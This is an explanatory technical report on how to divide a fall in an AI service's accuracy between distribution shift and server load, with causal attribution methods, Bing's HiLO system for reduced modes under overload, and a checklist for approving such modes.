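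The convention can mislead someone choosing a repair. Suppose a second airline measures 0.95 with neither stressor, 0.80 with shift alone, 0.85 with load alone and 0.70 with both. Its losses add, so its Shapley values are 15 points for shift and 10 for load, the same as the first airline's. Adding enough servers to remove the heavy load would raise its rate in a storm by 10 points, to 0.80. The same repair would raise the first airline's rate by 15 points, to 0.85.

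Reporting the interaction separately avoids the problem. The first airline would report 10 points for shift alone, 5 for load alone and 10 for the interaction, and the second would report 15, 10 and 0. The third figure is the additive interaction, which VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen call the standard interaction contrast in *Attributing Effects to Interactions* (2014).

Shapley values have two practical advantages over this three-part report. They are more precise, because each averages a stressor's effect over both levels of the other stressor, which gives it half the standard error of the interaction. There are also far fewer numbers to report when there are many causes, since ten causes have ten Shapley values but 1,013 possible interactions. With two causes, the three-part report is only one number longer, so there is little reason to leave it out.

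### Estimating the missing rates from records

Sometimes an operator has graded records from before and after a change but cannot replay anything. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) estimates the missing rates by giving some records more weight than others, then uses Shapley values to divide the total change among its causes.

The method starts with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The graph divides the data into mechanisms, each of which is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. In a simple graph for the airline, the topic of a question affects whether the answer is correct. The two mechanisms are then the mix of topics and the chance of a correct answer on each topic.

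Any of these mechanisms could contribute to a measured drop in accuracy. Suppose 4% of ordinary questions are about refunds, and the model answers 60% of them correctly and 94% of the others. During the storm, 15% of questions are about refunds. The refund rule also changes, and the model now answers only 40% of refund questions correctly, while its accuracy on the others stays at 94%. Overall accuracy falls from 92.6% to 85.9%.

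Next, for each possible set of mechanisms, the method estimates what accuracy would be if only those had changed. To estimate the effect of the new topics under the old rule, the airline reweights its ordinary records, counting each refund question 15/4 = 3.75 times and each other question 85/96 = 0.89 times. This gives an accuracy of 88.9%. To estimate the effect of the new rule with the old topics, the airline gives correct answers about refunds a weight of 40/60 and wrong ones a weight of 60/40, which gives an accuracy of 91.8%.

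Counting can give the weights for a few topics, but not for images or long texts. Zhang and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict which data set a record came from. If it is trained on equal numbers of ordinary and storm records, it should give a refund question a 79% probability of coming from the storm. The weight is the odds, 0.79/0.21, or about 3.75. For a variable with causes, they train one classifier on the variable and its causes and another on the causes alone, then divide the first classifier's odds by the second's.

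The last step is the Shapley division. The new topics lower performance by 3.7 points under the old rule and 5.9 under the new one, so their share of the drop is the average, 4.8. The new rule lowers performance by 0.8 points with the old topics and 3.0 with the new ones, so its share is 1.9. The shares always add up to the total change. With exact weights, a mechanism that did not change gets a share of zero, and one whose change improved performance gets a share of the opposite sign.

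*Why did the distribution change?*, an earlier paper by Budhathoki and colleagues, divides a change in the data, rather than a change in the model's performance, among its causes. Its method could therefore assign a large share to a variable that changed a lot but that the model ignores. Zhang and colleagues adapted the paper's causal framework so that only changes that affect performance count.

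The attribution also depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts Y from X and its average error rises. The whole increase should be attributed to X if X causes Y and the distribution of X has changed, or to Y if Y causes X and the distribution of Y has changed. The rise in error is the same in both cases, so someone who knows how the data are generated has to supply the graph.

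### How well the reweighting method works

Zhang and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data with five variables and 20,000 records, where they knew the cause. The method assigned the changes in accuracy to the mechanisms they had altered. In another test, they generated pictures of faces, altered between one and six of nine attributes, such as glasses or a smile, and checked whether the largest shares belonged to the altered attributes. The average score was roughly 90%, with a low of 72% when they altered two. If the score is the share of correct picks, random picks would average 22% for two attributes and 67% for six, so a high score is weaker evidence for the method when many attributes were altered.

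In a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care. They used data from patients in the US Midwest, leaving out many of the older ones, and then applied the model to 250 patients from the South. Age accounted for 29.5% of the increase in error. When they added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the increase shrank by 36.6%. Adding those patients helped, as the method had suggested, but the two percentages differ because retraining changes the model as well as the mix of ages.

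The estimates can be very noisy, so a share reported without a margin of error deserves little trust. In an artificial test, the correct share for a changed relation between X and Y was 0.169, in units of squared error. The reported errors imply that estimates from 1,000 records typically missed by about 0.18, more than the share itself. With 50,000 records, the typical miss was about 0.04. The test had its own scale of error, so these sample sizes do not carry over directly to the hospital data or to an airline.

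The method also assumes that the graph is right, that the records include every variable in it, and that the mechanisms can change independently. When Zhang and colleagues reversed an arrow in the graph in a test where only one mechanism had changed, the method split the change between two mechanisms. Every kind of input in the new data must also occur in the old data, because an input with no old records has nothing to weight.

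### Other divisions of the same drop

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide a drop in performance into three parts. The first comes from familiar inputs that were always hard and have become more frequent, the second from a change in the relation between inputs and answers, and the third from inputs that were rare or absent before. They measure the change in the relation only on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs common in both data sets.

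Each part of the drop suggests a different repair. In one test, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicted employment with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in how the model's inputs relate to employment. Cai and colleagues had withheld people's education from the model, and education differs between the states. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70% without any training data from Maryland.

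In another test, the researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under. The method attributed most of the accuracy drop to unseen inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data instead included people of all ages but too many young people, more of the drop came from inputs that had become more frequent. In that case, reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

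In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) always change the inputs before the relation between inputs and outcomes. They use Shapley values only afterwards, to score individual variables within each part of the drop. Their method requires a rough division of the variables instead of a full causal graph.

Applied to the airline's refund example, these methods give different answers from the same records.

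| Method | New topics | New refund rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the topics first, as Feng and colleagues do | 3.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Change the rule first | 5.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Shapley average, as Zhang and colleagues use | 4.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Shared distribution of Cai and colleagues, with both input parts combined | 5.4 points | 1.3 points |

All four rows add up to the same 6.7 points, and none contains an error. They differ because the new rule causes a larger drop when more passengers ask about refunds, and each method divides the extra drop differently. A statement such as "the new rule caused 28% of the drop" therefore means little without the method used to calculate it.

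An average drop in accuracy can also hide a much larger drop in one subgroup. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test whether any sizeable subgroup has lost much more accuracy than the rest, then look for variables that could explain it. One of their models predicted which patients would return to hospital. When they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% overall, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients.

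The tests pointed to the number of emergency visits, and Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test no longer showed a significant loss from changed inputs. In a service under load, the zeros left by timed-out lookups could mislead an analyst in the same way.

*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) combines reweighting with regression, so its estimate of each cause's share of the drop can still be right if part of the statistical model is wrong. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the Shapley approach to programs that outline structures in medical scans. It can estimate, for instance, how much a new annotation protocol would have changed performance if the scanners had stayed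 the same.

### Adding load to the causal graph

Such a graph could include load as a variable between the requests and the outcome. Load would depend on the number of passengers and the computation each question needs. Load and the question would both affect whether the answer is correct and on time. A software update would change this last mechanism, the chance of a correct and on-time answer to a given question at a given load.

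The experiments by Zhang, Cai, Singh and their colleagues used census records, hospital data, text and images, and did not include load as a cause. Performance engineers have data closer to what the airline needs. *The PetShop Dataset* (Hardt, Orchard and colleagues, 2023) records request counts, delays and availability in a cloud application every five minutes. It includes 68 performance problems that the researchers injected so that others could test methods for finding causes. Such data can help explain slow or missing answers, but dividing a fall in the timely-correct rate among its causes would also require graded answers.

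Reweighting individual requests in a log does not capture the effect of load, because each request affects how long the others wait. Suppose a server receives three questions a second. One in ten takes 1 second to process and the rest take 0.1 seconds, so utilisation is 57%. If three in ten took 1 second, utilisation would reach 111% and the queue would grow without limit. Tripling the weight of the 1-second questions in the old log would miss this, because every record would still contain the short wait measured at 57% utilisation.

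The airline could instead treat each five-minute window as one record, with its own mix of questions, load and success rate. That would capture the queue but leave only 12 records an hour. Wrong answers also lead to retries, which increase load, and load can cause more wrong answers. These graphs do not allow such loops, so the analyst would have to draw separate variables for each window, with arrows from one window to the next. Crossed replay avoids the queue problem because the test servers form a real queue.

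### When the log cannot separate the causes

All of these methods fail if unfamiliar questions arrive only during surges. Suppose the airline cannot run a replay, but its log covers a holiday rush with familiar questions, when the rate was 0.90. It then has three of the four rates, but the fourth, for unfamiliar questions at light load, could have many values.

| Missing rate | Shapley share of shift | Shapley share of load | Extra loss from the combination |
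| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| 0.85 | 15 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.75 | 20 points | 5 points | 0 points |
| 0.70 | 22.5 points | 2.5 points | −5 points |

Every row fits the log equally well. In the first row, unfamiliar questions reduce reliability only when the servers are busy, so adding capacity would solve the problem. In the last row, load does not reduce reliability any further on unfamiliar questions, so adding capacity would not help with them. If the log also lacked a holiday rush, any split from 0 to 25 points would be possible, even assuming that neither stressor ever improves reliability.

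A standard regression may hide the gap. If the analyst assumes that the two effects add, the regression will return the third row and can give it a narrow margin of error. That margin reflects only the number of requests. Another million requests from the next surge would narrow it further without testing whether the effects add.

Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, or positivity, meaning that each kind of input must have some chance of arriving at each level of load. Without it, according to *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, observations cannot support valid causal conclusions even when no hidden factor distorts the comparison. A combination may be missing by chance or because it cannot occur. If a few passengers ask about the new rule at quiet times, the airline can wait for more of these questions, but waiting will not help if they come only from the event that also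 brings the crowd.

A few records in the missing cell are not much better than none. With five unfamiliar questions at light load and a true rate of 0.85, the estimated rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The analyst could limit the comparison to topics that occur at both light and heavy load, but *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) points out that this changes the question. The result would describe those topics and not the unfamiliar ones that prompted the investigation. Replay and random routing avoid this problem because the engineers choose the load under which each question runs.

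### Load that the shift itself creates

Unfamiliar questions can create load by taking longer to answer, although so far we have treated shift and load as separate causes. Suppose the number of passengers stays the same, and the new questions alone push the servers from light load to heavy. Load is then a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its effect.

*A unification of mediation and interaction* (VanderWeele, 2014) divides the total effect of a cause into four parts. For the airline, the first is the 10 points lost to shift if load stays light. The second is the 5 points lost to the added load alone. The third is the extra 10 points lost because the added load meets shifted questions. The fourth is the loss from shift interacting with load that would have been there anyway, which is zero here because the servers would otherwise have been lightly loaded.

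These are the same numbers as before, but "the share due to load" now has at least four possible meanings.

| Meaning | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Loss that the added load would cause on familiar questions | 5 |
| Shapley value of load | 10 |
| Loss that enough extra servers would prevent | 15 |
| Loss that would have occurred without the shift | 0 |

The figure of 15 is the whole effect that passes through load, the sum of the second and third parts. The zero applies when looking for the original cause. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) also looks for original causes, so if a variable changes only because its causes have changed, it traces the change back to them. An engineer buying servers needs the 15, while one deciding whether to rewrite the refund page needs to know that the shift started the overload.

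Some heavy load usually occurs even without distribution shift. Suppose 20% of familiar questions and 60% of shifted ones are handled under heavy load, because shifted questions take longer. The timely-correct rate is then 0.94 for familiar questions and 0.76 for shifted ones. Of this 18-point difference, 10 points are the loss that shift causes at light load, and 2 come from the interaction between shift and the heavy load that already existed. The added load accounts for the other 6, of which 2 would occur even with familiar questions and 4 occur only because the questions are shifted.

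This calculation requires knowing how much load the shift created, which is hard to measure during a storm because a storm brings more passengers as well as new questions. Comparing storm days with quiet days would wrongly attribute the extra passengers' load to the new questions.

Replaying the storm's questions at two speeds, as in the factorial test, can show how much of the drop comes from the extra computation those questions need. Suppose the timely-correct rate is 0.81 when the questions arrive at the ordinary number per second, and 0.85 when they arrive slowly enough to keep the servers only as busy as in an ordinary hour. The extra computation then lowers the rate by 4 percentage points, even when no extra passengers arrive.

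## Choosing and checking the reduced modes used under load

In the next storm, the airline will again have more passengers than its servers can handle. It has to decide in advance whether to refuse to serve some of them or switch to a reduced mode, such as a smaller model or a shorter search. The main case here is Microsoft's search engine Bing, which has over a billion users a month. In *HiLO*, Risvik, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how Bing moves between reduced modes as load changes. They built the system, and the measurements are Microsoft's own.

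### The incident at Bing

Bing combines many services to answer one search, and several of them share models that run on graphics processors. Before HiLO, engineers released a feature that made more calls to one shared model service. The feature had passed a trial, but on only a fraction of Bing's traffic, so the model service had room for the extra calls. After the full release, one data centre was running near its limit when a load spike of under ten minutes pushed it past that limit.

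The model service reduced its work under its own overload rule and stayed available. But the services that called it had no rule for calling it less often, so delays and errors spread through them. Bing's relevance score, OneDCG, fell by 1.11 points. Stability, the share of repeated identical searches that return identical results, fell from about 90% to 63% and took over four hours to recover.

Relevance dipped again whenever load rose over the next two days, until engineers removed the extra calls. The harm outlasted the spike, as in a metastable failure, but part of it persisted because the extra calls were still in place.

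### A few modes for the whole product

Before HiLO (High Load Optimizer), each service chose its own reductions. If a dozen services have three levels each, the product can be in 531,441 states, far too many to test. HiLO allows six states for web search, from L0 (full quality) to L5 (the most severe reductions), and each state fixes the level of every participating service.

Every service reports a load factor, a normalised measure of how busy it is. A ranking service can base this on processor utilisation, while a service limited by the network can base it on queue length. HiLO combines the load factors every two minutes, selects a state and sends it to the services. Searches do not pass through HiLO, so it adds no delay to them. Each service also keeps its own overload rule and applies either that rule's level or HiLO's, whichever is more restrictive, so it is still protected if HiLO fails.

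The states mostly reduce how much work Bing does per search. One ranking model receives about 3% fewer calls at L1, 13% fewer at L3 and 29% fewer at L5, because other services send it fewer query variants and documents. Relevance falls by less than 0.1 points up to L3 and by 0.1 to 0.25 points at L4 and L5. Bing also planned to run fewer of the model's layers at L4 and L5, similar to the layer swapping in MorphServe, but had not deployed this when the paper appeared. Skipping the model entirely lowers relevance by far more than 0.5 points.

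To build the states, the owners of each service first list work they could cut, then estimate and test how much load each cut saves and how much it lowers quality. Next, if a service needs its callers to send less work, its owners agree on cuts with the callers' owners. This coordination was missing in the incident. Finally, product owners combine the service levels into states and test them end to end.

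If a reduced mode passes, engineers apply it to 0.5% of users for one or three days, then to 1% and 5%. They adjust or discard it if it harms users more than the targets allow. They also run capacity tests, which raise the load on a whole data centre to the level it has to survive, such as twice its usual peak.

Choosing and checking reduced modes often takes weeks to months. One service with over 90,000 small workflows needed three months of analysis. At first, Bing's teams updated their models faster than they could revalidate the reduced versions, so they made that validation part of normal model development.

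### How the modes performed

The table compares the incident with later events and tests. Load is a multiple of the data centre's usual peak traffic.

| Event | Load | Largest relevance loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident before HiLO | Not reported | 1.11 points |
| Nine surges in January 2026 | 1.02 to 2.38 | 0.425 points |
| Model overload in Asia-Pacific | 0.94 | 0.14 points |
| US data centre offline for over 30 hours | Not reported | 0.38 points |
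| Two synthetic tests without HiLO | 2.06 and 2.13 | 0.05 points |
| Two synthetic tests with HiLO | 2.06 and 2.16 | None |

The worst loss in January came at the highest load and stayed within Bing's limit of 0.5 points. Availability remained above its 99.95% target throughout.

The synthetic tests are weak evidence that HiLO protects relevance, because Bing lost almost no relevance without it. Doubling the traffic lowered relevance by at most 0.05 points, while a ten-minute spike in the incident had lowered it by 1.11. The tests raised traffic slowly and did not include a new feature that multiplied calls to one model. However, fewer searches in the tests returned no results with HiLO on. Risvik and colleagues consider the production surges more representative than the tests.

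The Asia-Pacific overload lasted about six hours a day for two days, although traffic never exceeded its usual peak. A rule that counted searches would have missed the overload, but the load factors rose because a model was short of capacity. The paper contrasts the 0.14-point loss during this overload with the 1.11-point loss in the earlier incident, but HiLO was not the only difference between the two events.

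When Microsoft took the US data centre offline for maintenance, two others absorbed its traffic, and one of them had too little capacity for a model that runs on graphics processors. Each time HiLO reduced the load, the load factor fell, full quality returned, and the model became overloaded again. This continued for hours, until engineers added capacity. Bing could have held the reduced state for longer, but it retries full quality early because reduced states cost it revenue.

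A reduced mode that works well can also hide a problem. In another case at Bing, a model shortage put several data centres into reduced states every day for over two weeks, while relevance and error rates stayed within limits. Bing now tracks how often it enters reduced states, how deep the reductions are and how long they last.

Other user measures worsened more than relevance. In experiments on live users, Bing's measure of content freshness fell by about 11% at L1 and by 14% to 15% at L2. Mobile users rephrased their searches 3.5% more often at L1, a sign that the first results had not satisfied them. The paper gives these results only for the two mildest states and warns that such measures can worsen further in more severe ones.

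### Modes tested on ordinary traffic

Bing's live experiments probably provide little information about the searches that arrive in a surge. The longest of the nine surges in January lasted about three hours. Even if all nine had lasted three hours, they would have taken up less than 4% of the month. An experiment of one to three days therefore measures mostly ordinary searches.

The loss of freshness could matter more during a surge than on a quiet day. Few people normally need a page from the past hour, but many do after an earthquake, and the surge in their searches would switch Bing to a state that shows less recent content. This is an inference, because the paper does not report what people searched for during the surges.

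The production figures come from real surges, so they show that average relevance held up on the searches that arrived. But they don't isolate the effect of the reduced state, because the searches, the load and the state all changed together. Suppose ordinary searches score 60 points at full quality and 59.7 in a reduced state. A surge then adds an equal number of easier searches, which would score 62 at full quality but score 60.5 in the reduced state. The operator sees the average rise from 60 to 60.1. At full quality it would have been 61, so the reduced state lowered it by 0.9 points, almost twice Bing's limit. If the new searches were harder than usual, the reduced state would look worse than it is.

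Bing could measure this by leaving a random 1% of searches at full quality during each surge, as long as the services they need still have spare capacity. It could also replay a surge's recorded searches at low load, once in each state. HiLO can already apply a chosen state to a tagged share of traffic, but Risvik and colleagues report no such comparison.

The extra loss under shift may be small for some modes. *Dr.LLM* (2025) trained small routers to decide which layers of a language model to skip or repeat for each input. On kinds of questions the routers had not been trained on, accuracy fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Bing's plan to drop layers for all searches is cruder, so it might do worse. The *Dr.LLM* figure also does not come from a system under heavy load.

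### Other ways to respond to overload

Meta compared several responses to heavy load before it built its own system. In *Defcon*, Meza, Gowda and colleagues (2023) rate them as follows.

| Response | Extra servers | Engineering effort | Effect on users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spare capacity | Prohibitively high | None | Possibly none |
| Refusing requests before they enter a data centre | None | Medium | High |
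| Limits set by each service | None | High | Medium |
| Switching off features | None | High | Low |

These ratings are judgements by engineers who chose the last option, and they do not consider distribution shift.

**Spare capacity** is the only response here that keeps full quality for everyone, so the operator has no reduced mode to test on unfamiliar inputs. But Bing would need capacity for 2.38 times its usual peak to cover a load that lasts a few hours a month, and it cannot get enough graphics processors. It uses the spare capacity it has by first spreading a surge across data centres. In all nine January surges, it spent less time in a reduced mode than the load spent above its usual peak.

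**Refusing requests** is the worst option for users in Meta's ratings, but it can be the better choice when the reduced mode handles unfamiliar questions badly. Suppose 1,500 passengers write to the airline each minute. The full model can answer 1,000 of them, and the reduced mode can answer all 1,500.

| Questions | Response | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | Full model, refuse the rest | 900 | 100 | 500 |
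| Familiar | Reduced mode | 1,275 | 225 | 0 |
| About the new rule | Full model, refuse the rest | 800 | 200 | 500 |
| About the new rule | Reduced mode | 750 | 750 | 0 |

The reduced mode answers 1.5 times as many questions as the full model, so it gives more correct answers only if its accuracy is more than two-thirds of the full model's. This is true for familiar questions (85% against 90%) but not for questions about the new rule (50% against 80%). A passenger who is refused an answer also knows that they still need one, although they may try again and add to the load.

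*Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, from Amazon Web Services, objects more generally to backup methods that rarely run, because they are hard to test under realistic overload and can hide bugs for years. Around 2001, Amazon's shopping site read delivery times from a cache on each web server. If a cache failed, its server queried the main database instead. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and the queries locked up the database. The whole site went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses, which used the same database.

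The article advises engineers to make the main method more reliable and, if they can't avoid a backup, to run it in production as often as possible. Bing's 16 planned capacity tests in January are one way to do that. AWS still allows for reduced service, and its current list of practices includes graceful degradation and emergency levers alongside throttling, short queues and limits on retries.

**Limits set by each service** need no central controller and can take effect between HiLO's decisions, which are two minutes apart. They suit services that share little with others. In the Bing incident, such a limit protected the model service but not the search results, so HiLO uses these limits only as a backup.

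**Manual switches** let a person judge what caused a surge, but people can be slow to use them. An operator who saw that an earthquake was the cause could leave the news features on. In October 2022, demand for Facebook rose unexpectedly at around 5 in the morning. Operators switched off the first set of features about 95 minutes later and a second set 40 minutes after that. This prevented an outage, but a response that slow would have come too late for the spike that damaged Bing's results, which lasted less than ten minutes.

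### Choosing a model for each request

**Per-request routing** sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model, so a surge doesn't have to reduce quality for everyone. Bing rejected this approach because a router adds complexity and its mistakes lower quality even when servers are idle. A router that ignores load can also create queues. *HW-Router* (2026) reports a case where requests piled up at one small model while the others had almost no queue.

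Da and Kalyvianaki (2026) tested *RouteBalance*, a router that weighs expected quality, cost and current queues together. On a cluster with models of four sizes, a router that ignored load sent 55% of requests to the largest model however busy that model was. Its mean response time rose from 5.9 to 14.3 seconds as traffic grew from 12 to 42 requests a second. Over the same range, RouteBalance cut the largest model's share from 39% to 32% and kept its mean response time below 5 seconds, without lowering quality. Another language model graded the answers, so the quality scores are only approximate.

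The case for treating requests differently is strongest when retries are common. In the surge that Sanabria modelled, switching everyone to the weaker model made the queue grow faster. Suppose instead that 30% of users have simple tasks, on which the weaker model fails only 5% of the time, and that 30% of those failures lead to a retry. Switching only these users keeps the load at 98% of capacity, compared with 111% if everyone stays on the strong model. But by the same arithmetic, the load would exceed capacity again if a shift raised the weaker model's failure rate on these tasks above about 35%.

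Evidence is mixed on how well routers handle unfamiliar questions. Da and Kalyvianaki removed one source of questions at a time from RouteBalance's training data, and quality changed by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *LLM Router* (2026), routers trained only on science and technology questions scored 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points lower on the humanities and social sciences than routers trained on a full mix. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that when cost was ignored, none of its routers beat always using the best single model on unfamiliar questions.

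Routers also perform worst where the choice of model matters most. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), routers picked a model that answered wrongly 5 to 12 times as often on hard questions as on easy ones. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained routers on general instructions, for which the smallest of four models was the right choice 79% of the time. Standard routers often learned to choose it every time. On medical questions, the smallest model answered correctly 43% of the time and the largest 83%, so a router that always chose the smallest would lose 40 percentage points of accuracy. The exact gap is uncertain because a length limit cut off over half of the medical answers.

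These shift tests do not show whether a router's mistakes do more harm as queues grow. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) treats limited capacity and a changing mix of questions as one problem. Its router penalizes the use of computing power and memory more heavily as they become scarce, which steers requests away from busy models.

### A checklist for approving a mode

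The Bing case suggests four checks before an operator lets a system switch to a mode by itself.

| Check | Test | Reason to reject or restrict the mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality on shifted inputs | Grade full and reduced answers to questions recorded in past surges | It fails on a topic that surges bring, even if its average is good |
| Capacity saved after retries | Measure computation per finished task, not per answer | The remaining saving is too small for the planned peak |
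| Recovery time | End a test surge but keep sending unfamiliar questions | The system stays in the mode or keeps switching back and forth |
| Disclosure to users | Ask users whether they can tell that they received reduced service | They could act on a worse answer without knowing it |

The limit on quality loss for shifted inputs should apply to each important topic as well as to the average. An average loss of 0.5 points, Bing's limit, could mean that 5% of searches lose 10 points each and the rest lose nothing. If the airline has no recordings of a past surge, it can write test questions about an invented rule change. It should repeat the test after every model update.

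**Capacity saved after retries.** Bing estimates each level's saving at a constant number of requests per second, so the estimate excludes any extra searches the level causes. Suppose 20% of mobile searches lead to another attempt. The 3.5% relative increase measured at L1 would raise this share to 20.7% and the number of searches by 0.9%, cancelling more than a quarter of the 3% saving in calls to the ranking model. If the share rose to 22.4% among the searches made during a surge, the whole saving would disappear. The increase on desktop was close to zero, so the problem may be limited to some users.

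A smaller model's longer answers can also offset some of its speed advantage. Garg and Sagtani found that the smallest model produced 50% to 65% more tokens than the largest on coding tasks. If the smallest model took half as long per token, its answers would still take 75% to 83% as long as the largest model's.

To measure recovery time, Risvik and colleagues count relevance as recovered when its five-minute average returns to within 0.05 points of its level before the surge, and stability as recovered when it reaches 90%. An operator should also record when the system returns to full quality. The test has to include unfamiliar questions after the surge ends, because retries caused by wrong answers can keep the load too high for the system to switch back.

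**Disclosure to users.** The HiLO paper does not discuss telling users that a reduced state is active. Users can see some reductions, such as when HiLO removes suggestions from Copilot Search, Bing's conversational search, and eventually hides the whole tab. But they cannot tell that a ranking model has processed fewer documents, or that a smaller model wrote an answer about refunds.

The airline could add a line to each reduced answer saying that the assistant is busy and linking to the new refund rule. Companies that build on a model through its API need the response data to include the mode, or they may mistake a deliberate reduction for a fault in their own systems. A notice could lead some passengers to wait and others to ask again at once, so the airline should measure retries with the notice in place.
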